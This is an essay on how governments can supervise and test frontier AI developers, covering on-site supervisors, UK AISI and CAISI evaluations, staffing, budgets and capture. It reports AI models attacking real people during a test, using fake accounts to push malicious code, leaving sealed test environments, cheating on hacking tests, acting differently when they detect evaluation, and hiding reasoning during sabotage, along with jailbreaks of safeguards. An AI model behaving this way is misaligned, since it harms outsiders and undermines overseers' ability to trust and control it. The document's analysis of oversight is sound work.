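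The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They have an office on site and can go almost anywhere without warning. They walk around the plant, read the operators' logs, watch safety tests and sit in on meetings. Inspectors don't have to be able to run the reactor, and they can call in specialists from a regional office when something looks odd. The agency reassigns inspectors after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

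Inspectors stationed on site can still miss things. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid over several years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant, but it was workers who found the cavity, during repairs in March 2002.

Bank examiners work in a similar way. American regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks and examine smaller ones every 12 to 18 months. The examiners read internal risk reports, check samples of loans and interview staff. They grade a bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as its capital, management and ability to pay out cash, and a bad grade can stop it from buying other banks.

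Wills proposes applying this to AI by having lawmakers ban certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of compute, unless the developer accepts supervision. This would also close much of the internal-use gap, because supervision would start with the training run. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees at every level. At first they might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, withdraw a company's licence.

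In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the leading labs as part of a larger plan for legislation. Their usefulness to regulators would depend largely on who employed them and whether anyone had to act on their reports. Evaluators who could only write memos would be well informed but would lack a bank examiner's authority.

### From a question to an order

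Nobody has yet supervised a frontier developer in this way, but a team might consist of two people who have trained large models, a computer security specialist, an airline accident investigator, a former bank examiner and a lawyer. Only the two who have trained models would need to understand in detail how neural networks work.

Each morning the team would read the alerts from the developer's monitoring systems and find out what staff had done about them. Once a week it would get an updated list of the models in training and in use, showing everything each one could access. Its members would attend the meetings where the developer decides whether to release a model, and talk privately to the people who ran the tests. Every few months the team would study one subject in depth, such as protection against theft, with help from a testing body like UK AISI.

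Suppose such a team had been at OpenAI on 27 June 2026. A supervisor sees the alert and asks the on-call staff why models in a sealed test are moving around the company's network. To ask this, an official only needs to know what "sealed" means. If the answer is vague, the team asks for a written explanation within two days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the team issues a formal finding and gives OpenAI three days to isolate the test environment. If OpenAI misses the deadline, the head of the agency orders it to suspend the evaluation. Fines and the loss of a licence would come only after that.

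The main attack began 11 days after the alert, so officials would have had time for all of these steps up to the order if they had moved quickly. They might not have. The on-call staff knew the systems well and thought the evaluation could continue, and a supervisor might easily have believed them. But the question would at least have come from somebody who had no stake in finishing the evaluation.

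This sequence gives officials options between letting a developer carry on and telling it to stop. They can start by asking a question and let the company's own engineers find the answer. In working out an explanation, the engineers may notice a problem before the officials do.

### What went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can also see a problem clearly and fail to do enough about it. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, frightened customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were ready to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

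The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a critical review of its own work that April. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2021 supervisors had criticised its plans for handling a cash shortage, and in the summer of 2022 they had lowered its grade for management. They were preparing to lower its grade for interest-rate risk as well. Since that summer they had also been drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed. In the review, the Federal Reserve blamed, among other things, a habit of collecting more evidence and seeking consensus before acting.

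These officials did not lack expertise. Losing money on bonds when interest rates rise is one of the oldest problems in banking, and the officials had the bank's own figures. Their failure counts against the view that better-informed regulators would be enough. It also counts against the claim that regulators instinctively tell companies to slow down, since these regulators had good reason to do so and took more than a year to do it.

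AI supervisors might have even less time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of their damage within 13 hours. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of delay by changing the default, as Congress did for new medicines in 1962. A serious finding could become an order after, say, 14 days unless a named official signs a statement explaining why it shouldn't.

However, automatic rules work only as well as the measurements they rely on. Since 1991, American banking law has imposed automatic penalties on banks that run short of capital. These didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because its official capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds and looked healthy. An AI rule that depended on a developer's own test scores could fail in the same way.

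### Secrecy, discretion and cost

Supervisors would learn about unreleased models, training methods and weaknesses in a company's security. That would make them an attractive target for spies, as Wills acknowledges. A supervisor can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and taking no copies, but a careless or dishonest official could still do a lot of damage.

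Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge how well supervisors do their job. The grades that US supervisors give banks are confidential, partly because a bad grade could start a run. Most people learned how many warnings Silicon Valley Bank had received only after it collapsed. The risk of a run is less obvious for an AI developer, so AI supervisors could probably publish more, for instance by releasing their findings after six months with the dangerous technical details removed.

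The objection about discretion looks stronger after the events of June 2026. Officials who can decide when to ask questions, warn or delay can also use those powers to punish a company they dislike. A supervisor who delays a release for three weeks by asking more questions might do as much harm as an export order, and far fewer people would notice. Wills accepts that supervision can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would help, though a company that depends on the same officials for its next release may not want to sue them.

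On the other hand, discretion is more dangerous when the officials who have it are badly informed. The officials who issued the June order learned about the jailbreak from another company's chief executive and had a day to react. A team that had followed Fable's development would already have known how its safeguards worked, and might have asked for a better classifier and left the models online.

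Stationing officials inside an AI developer may also discourage employees from writing down their doubts, because they know the officials can read their messages. Both the officials and the company's managers would then know less. Bank examiners have long faced this problem, and they deal with it partly by treating banks that report their own mistakes more leniently. Wills expects AI developers to respond to the same incentive.

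Supervision would cost little because there are so few frontier developers. Placing ten officials at each of six companies would take 60 people and cost $30 million a year, even at $500,000 each. The developers would spend more than that on answering questions and waiting for replies, and costs would grow if supervisors gradually extended their work to smaller companies or lesser risks. If a government wanted to start now, recruiting the 60 officials would probably take much longer than finding the money.

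## How government testers examine a model and what the results show

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. UK AISI measured how well the model could attack a computer network and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The case shows how a government body tests a model and how much it can then tell a developer or a minister.

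### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Developers have usually done so, but in September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep three more models from foreign testers until American authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute still got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and later to Mythos 5.2. The American government's testing framework is still secret, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests it contains little so far.

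The testers then choose a danger to look for. UK AISI concentrates on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that ministers dropped bias, discrimination and wider social harms from the institute's work when they renamed it in February 2025. The institute has found that models' knowledge of biology and chemistry goes well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. For Mythos Preview, the obvious danger to test for was hacking.

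In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common hacking test, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can repeat the challenge many times. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could do before April 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. But a model that solves separate puzzles may still fail at a real attack, which requires taking many steps in the right order and recovering from mistakes. UK AISI therefore built an imitation company network, "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to capture completely.

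Testers want to see the most a model can do, because an attacker would also keep trying. UK AISI switches off some safety filters so that refusals don't hide what the model is able to do. It also has to decide how long the model may work, since every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads or writes costs money. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute has capped attempts at 2.5 million tokens to compare models fairly, but has used up to 100 million in other experiments. Results under the lower cap probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve, especially with the newest models, which benefit most from more tokens.

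As a baseline, UK AISI estimated that human professionals would take about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A single success is enough to show that Mythos Preview can take over the practice network, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would succeed. A model could easily get 3 successes in 10 with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase alone could be luck, but the newer version also captured "Cooling Tower", a second network that no model had captured before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

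UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The practice network had no security monitoring or active defenders, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The test therefore did not show whether the model could break into a well-protected bank's network.

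A minister can act on this conclusion, for example by telling small firms to improve their security before similar models become widely available. It is less useful to Anthropic's engineers, who can't learn from a measurement of ability what to change in the model. It mainly helps the company decide who should get the model and how strong the safeguards need to be. If government testers only measured ability, officials would know how worried to be, but they could only advise a developer to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

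### What testers told developers to fix

Tests of safeguards produce more specific advice. When testers get past a protection, they can show the developer exactly how they did it. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

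Government staff told one of the best-informed companies in the industry about two faults in its own product, and the repair took a day. This is a clear counterexample to the argument that regulators know too little to oversee AI developers.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over a longer period, every week from May 2025. It began with ChatGPT Agent and later added GPT-5, using tools that OpenAI doesn't give the public. Testing this often lets the developer fix a weakness and the testers then try to get around the fix.

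Safeguards improved in this period. UK AISI's specialists needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers also run their own tests, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the institute's work. Several hours of expert effort will deter most people but not a well-funded criminal group.

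UK AISI learned most about how a model behaves from an accident. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models that had access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 came from Mythos 5's 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

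The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The attacks are therefore hard to excuse as honest mistakes about whether the setting was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

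Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day. Both organisations found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being tested. Officials who could only call for a slowdown would have had no view on which explanation was right.

The accident also shows that skilled testers can lose control of a dangerous test. The evaluation began on 25 July, but UK AISI's security team did not notice unusual data transfers until 28 July. It then contained the problem within about an hour. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and started monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, whose models had also gone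 beyond the limits of the test, said it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer practices.

Developers don't have to follow any of this advice. Testing bodies in different countries also use different methods, which OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A company that gets a bad result from one institute can therefore point to a better result from another.

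### Why a good result proves little

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by watching the model use it. They can't prove in the same way that it lacks one, or that it will never misbehave. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *f* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent test runs all go well is (1 − *f*)^*n*. After *n* clean runs, testers who want to be 95% confident can rule out only failure rates above

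1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

People use the leading models far more than a million times a day, so many failures could still occur even if a model passed 10,000 test runs without one. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and that testers have to rely on a limited set of substitutes.

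The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere is harder to defend when the model can recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the institute examined before release considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, as a driver does on noticing a police car, so testers may learn little about how it behaves at other times.

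But a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for not publishing enough to tell. Anthropic found signs that test awareness had influenced one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for test awareness.

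Tests could make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. OpenAI studied models that reason a great deal about what a tester might be looking for, and found that they heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one would expect better behaviour under observation. A model may be more likely to ignore a warning when it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so tests may be a better guide to which of two models is safer than to how safe either one is.

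Cheating can also distort the results, because a model that gets the right answer by breaking the rules can look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models in one set of hacking tests broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats these figures as lower limits because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

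Some models now do so well that the tests can't measure them properly. In May 2026 the newest models succeeded at so many of UK AISI's short hacking tasks that the institute couldn't put a firm upper limit on their ability. Shah reports that the institute estimated performance on such tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. If the length of task that models can manage doubles at the faster rate, testers whose hardest task takes a skilled person 20 hours would need one of nearly 120 hours a year later. They would have to pay an expert for about three working weeks to time it.

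Testers can also watch a model's actions and read the reasoning it writes down as it works. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report in May 2026 and concluded that these methods largely work now, but that they depend on features of today's models that future models might not have. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists more than twenty ways this could happen. The case for releasing a new model also rests partly on scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, and the experts disagreed about whether these provide meaningful evidence at all.

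*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these features were already weakening by December, a few of them faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. The institute had seen an example of the problem earlier, when it looked at cases in which a model continued an act of sabotage already under way. What Mythos Preview told users didn't match its own reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. The institute didn't know why the figures differed.

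### How well developers understand their models

Developers know that their models work but not how, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. This weakens the argument from ignorance, which holds that companies understand the technology and officials don't. Developers steer a model by trying changes and watching the results, without fully understanding why a change worked. Even the researchers behind the main advances in interpretability wouldn't claim to be close to a full explanation. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the field's senior researchers, has said that a large part of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

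Researchers first hoped to find single neurons (the small units that make up a network) that each stood for one concept, such as "cat". When that failed, they looked for combinations of neurons instead, with promising results in 2023. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams then mapped the concepts in the same model and got different answers, and using the maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

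AI tools may be making models easier to interpret. In 2023, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model. In October 2026, with the help of modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a sample of 500 had one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted anybody could guarantee a complete picture this way, since a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. Frontier models also have far more neurons than GPT-2 XL.

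Developers still know much more than officials, including what data they trained a model on, which earlier versions failed, and what thousands of employees have noticed while using it. They can also retrain the model, which an outside tester can't. But a law can give officials access to records and models, and a government can hire people who have trained models themselves. The companies can't fully explain to officials why a model behaves as it does, because they don't fully understand it themselves.

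Overseers may not need to understand the mechanisms inside a model to know what to change. Anthropic oversees its own products without fully understanding them. Its engineers mostly fix a fault by seeing the model fail, retraining it or adding a filter, and testing it again. Government testers can also find faults and test the fixes, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

Hyperdimensional compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before they understood the physics. In 1852, while scientists were still working out the laws of thermodynamics, Congress required inspectors to test steamboat boilers under pressure. But people had learned what to inspect partly from boilers that exploded. Semafor points out that society couldn't risk learning that way if an AI system could permanently escape human control.

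The developers' own lack of understanding also makes it more reasonable to advise slowing down. If nobody can explain why a model attacked real people in a test, an expert and an official who has never trained a model might recommend waiting for the same reason.

### When models outstrip every overseer

A more radical argument is that disclosure and expertise will both stop helping once AI systems are far more capable than any human. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume the people in charge and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A parliament can supervise a central bank because its members can follow the bank's reasons, at least with advice. If they couldn't do so even with advice, hearings and published documents would achieve little.

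Rost's other paper applies this to existing oversight of AI. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess the method if a law forced the company to disclose it. With a frontier model, an overseer might have all the weights and training records and still not know what the model will do, especially if it behaves differently in tests. Rost contrasts frontier models, whose abilities nobody can count, with nuclear plants, where inspectors can count the centrifuges without being as clever as the plant's builders.

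This problem is deeper than regulators' lack of expertise, because outside experts don't have the missing knowledge either. Hiring better officials wouldn't solve it, and the developer's engineers would have the same problem.

The evidence that this is already happening is fairly thin. Rost was the only person who rated the six oversight arrangements, and acknowledges that the cases can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weak institutions. The FDA, which has strong legal powers, did best of the five that oversee AI, although it has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, many of them more complex than COMPAS. UK AISI got the lowest rating for its ability to correct or halt a system because it can't compel a developer to do anything. Parliament could give it that power without anyone gaining technical expertise.

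Overseers can also sometimes judge a system's results without following its reasoning. A weak chess player can't work out why a grandmaster made a move but can recognise checkmate. Judging by results works for a computer program that passes or fails a clear test. It works less well for advice on economic policy, where a mistake might take ten years to show, or for an answer that someone has good reason to suspect is a lie.

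Overseers could use other AI systems to help them. UK AISI notes that developers commonly use one frontier model to monitor another, and Rost accepts that a weaker supervisor can partly oversee a stronger model. But somebody has to check the monitor too. If the same company trained both models in much the same way, they may share faults.

Governments could also try to stop the gap from becoming so wide. UK AISI argues that developers can take practical steps now to keep models open to oversight. One example would be to avoid designs in which a model does all its reasoning internally instead of in text that people can read. An official could make that a condition of release without having to outthink the model, because it is a specific technical instruction. The restriction might make some models slower or less capable, so developers would have a reason to resist it.

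Rost concedes that even in the extreme case, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal architecture. Officials would then be in roughly the position the argument from ignorance describes, but so would the developer's experts. It would be hard to know when to give the order. A government could decide in advance that unreliable tests are a reason to stop, for example if testers could no longer tell whether a model had passed because it was safe or because it had recognised the test. Noticing that would take expertise, and UK AISI is already tracking some of the warning signs.

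## Staff, money and independence

An official can question a developer's engineers without being able to do their job. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work "contributory expertise" and the ability to discuss that work as an equal with its practitioners "interactional expertise". Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by observing physicists for decades. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify which answers were the physicist's. Seven couldn't, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

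An AI regulator with interactional expertise, gained by spending years among engineers, could probably follow their disputes, notice when an answer avoids the question and know which document to ask for next. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a similar aim for congressional staff, who need enough technical literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

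To acquire interactional expertise, though, officials would have to spend months or years talking to people who build frontier models, most of whom work for the companies. Testing also takes practical skill. Someone who can only talk about jailbreaks probably won't find a new one, so a testing body needs many people who have built or attacked models themselves. A regulator that can call on such a body may need only a few such people on its own staff.

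### Law, biology and the objection to technologists

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn laws into workable rules and check that companies obey them. When they wrote, both the EU and the United States required developers to report very large training runs to the government. But nobody had a method for checking whether a company was carrying one out, a problem that a lawyer drafting the requirement could easily have missed.

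Computer scientists also lack some of the expertise that oversight requires. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI specialists getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax at home. It refused at first, but answered after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. A programmer can see that the safeguard failed, but it takes a microbiologist to tell whether the recipe would work. A security specialist can judge whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a real network, and a lawyer can judge whether an order to fix it would survive in court.

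Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, objects that governments already defer too much to technologists. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, counted only four people with non-technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee. His best example is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report has detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve.

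Economists are the right people to judge whether the cost of computing power keeps newcomers out of AI. Mittelsteadt thinks that in most cases it doesn't, which is hard to believe of frontier models, since they can cost more than $100 million to train. But he is right that engineers asked to plan a machine will tend to do so without asking whether anyone needs it, and that someone else should ask.

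Mittelsteadt accepts that most public bodies have too little technical capacity. He mainly objects to giving technologists the top posts and leaving everyone else out, a complaint that fits Washington in 2026 less well. President Trump's first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out, and Trump has since put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy. The government's technical experts had little say in the June order against Anthropic.

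Matthieu Delescluse, who worked for years on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges, has headed the European Union's AI safety unit since January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. This could work well if his staff know the models and he can follow what they tell him. It is more worrying that the unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the law.

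### What governments spend

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund, so it can spend about $15 million this year.

UK AISI has £66 million a year, according to its website, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May. That is nearly nine times CAISI's budget if one counts only the money from Congress, and nearly six times if one includes the loan. This is why published comparisons differ. The Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer, which included the loan, put it at almost six times.

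The gap may widen. HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would be £40 million a year. The government had already promised the institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

In the United States, a bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what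 it does now, only "a little bit better".

For scale, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour.

| Annual budget or proposal | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's money from Congress | $10 million | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| The same, with this year's half of the loan | $15 million | 2 hours |
| CAISI under the House bill | $20 million | 2 hours 40 minutes |
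| UK AISI | about $88 million | 11 hours 30 minutes |
| CAISI under Obernolte's proposal | $100 million | 13 hours |

An overseer can spend far less than a developer because examining a model costs much less than building one. Even so, $10 million would pay for only 20 specialists at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. The most demanding tests need long runs, so it matters that UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

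The comparison is similar for staff. By the spring of 2026, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, its parent department. Transformer says this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean CAISI has about 30 people.

The EU AI Office is larger, but most of its staff don't work on the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the staff who work on the most capable models are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement.

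Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the job will probably take more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). These figures come at least partly from groups that want strict enforcement, and nobody has enough experience of the work to check them. But the Commission has asked for 38 extra posts in the 2027 budget, so it evidently agrees that it needs more people. If all 38 went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, about half the estimated need.

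### Competing with the companies for staff

A larger budget won't fill these posts if civil service rules limit what each person can earn. The British government exempted UK AISI from its usual pay limits, and staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Presumably they came for reasons other than pay, such as early access to several companies' unreleased models and the chance to do something useful with it. That may be enough to recruit a hundred people, but it would probably work less well for a regulator, whose staff spend much of their day drafting letters to lawyers.

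Rigid EU pay scales have slowed hiring at the AI Office, according to Dagens PS. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, so public bodies are also competing with one another. According to the article, British ministers also gave the institute an advantage by freeing it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

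Governments can afford to pay specialists more. Hiring 60 of them at $500,000 each instead of $195,000 would cost about $18 million more a year. That exceeds CAISI's entire current budget but is trivial for a national government. The political difficulty is greater, because ministers would have to explain why a 28-year-old programmer earns several times as much as a hospital doctor.

Governments can also recruit people for a few years at a time. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should be able to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays suit a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Computer Weekly reported that Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said 12 months is equivalent to "three generations of frontier AI models".

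But enforcement can be slow, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank, and a company facing an official on a two-year contract may only have to wait for the official to leave. A regulator could rotate its AI specialists but keep permanent lawyers and generalist investigators, who would remember what the company promised last time.

In a secondment, an employer lends a worker to the government for a fixed period, after which the worker returns. Britain's technology department has offered year-long secondments to people from industry. An engineer on loan from a developer could teach officials a great deal about how companies run evaluations, but shouldn't judge that developer's next model or a competitor's.

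The EU has also recruited advisers who keep their university jobs. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to The Brussels Times. This is a cheap way to get advice on a difficult question, but it doesn't replace full-time staff, because a professor who also has to teach can't spend a whole week going through a developer's logs.

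### Charging the industry

A government that doesn't want to spend taxpayers' money could charge developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies. In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines for its reviews. It negotiates these deadlines with the industry, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years.

Frontier developers could easily afford a similar charge. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $17 million, more than CAISI has for the whole year. Raising $100 million equally from six developers would cost each about $17 million.

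Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, particularly if it earns more by approving more products or if the industry can bargain over the rate. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one payer would also noticeably reduce the regulator's budget. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by setting the levy in law as a share of revenue, collecting it like a tax, and giving the regulator a fixed budget that doesn't depend on how many models it approves. Companies then couldn't withhold funding over decisions they disliked.

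A regulator funded by fees can still be accountable. Rost rated the FDA's accountability for medical devices that use AI as strong because the agency publishes its decisions, holds public hearings with outside advisers and can withdraw a product. But Rost didn't examine the effect of fees, so the rating doesn't show that they are harmless.

### Hiring from the companies overseen

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who came from the industry, hope to return to it and talk to its staff every day may start to find its arguments more reasonable than anyone else's. A regulator that wants interactional expertise needs this daily contact, so it can't avoid the risk altogether.

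UK AISI is an obvious place to look for regulatory capture. The idea for it came out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It now tests those companies' models. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its scientific leaders have run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic.

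Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 at the start would have grown to more than $20 million, ignoring dilution from new share issues. Selling was expensive, but it protected against a conflict of interest, because nobody could have trusted a chair with that much at stake to be impartial about Anthropic.

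UK AISI's results don't suggest that the industry has captured it. Its testers have broken the safeguards of its leaders' former employers as well as everyone else's. But this is limited evidence of independence, because companies benefit from finding their flaws in private, and the institute keeps much of its research private. Publishing results that could cost a company sales is better evidence, and the institute did so when it reported how Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test.

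The British government has other ties to the companies. The October package includes a new AI laboratory for biological security, separate from UK AISI. The laboratory will get up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, more than the £120 million of new money for UK AISI, which tests those models. Even if every tester is scrupulous, ministers might hesitate to offend companies that are giving the government so much.

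Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help, but they would limit how a regulator could use its scarce specialists. If 10 of a testing body's 30 specialists came from OpenAI and the rules barred them from working on OpenAI's models, only 20 could test each OpenAI release. A one-year ban on joining a developer after leaving government would cost a specialist with a $2 million offer a great deal of money, and would deter some good people from applying. A shorter ban, combined with a rule against negotiating for a job with a company while working on its case, might be a better compromise.

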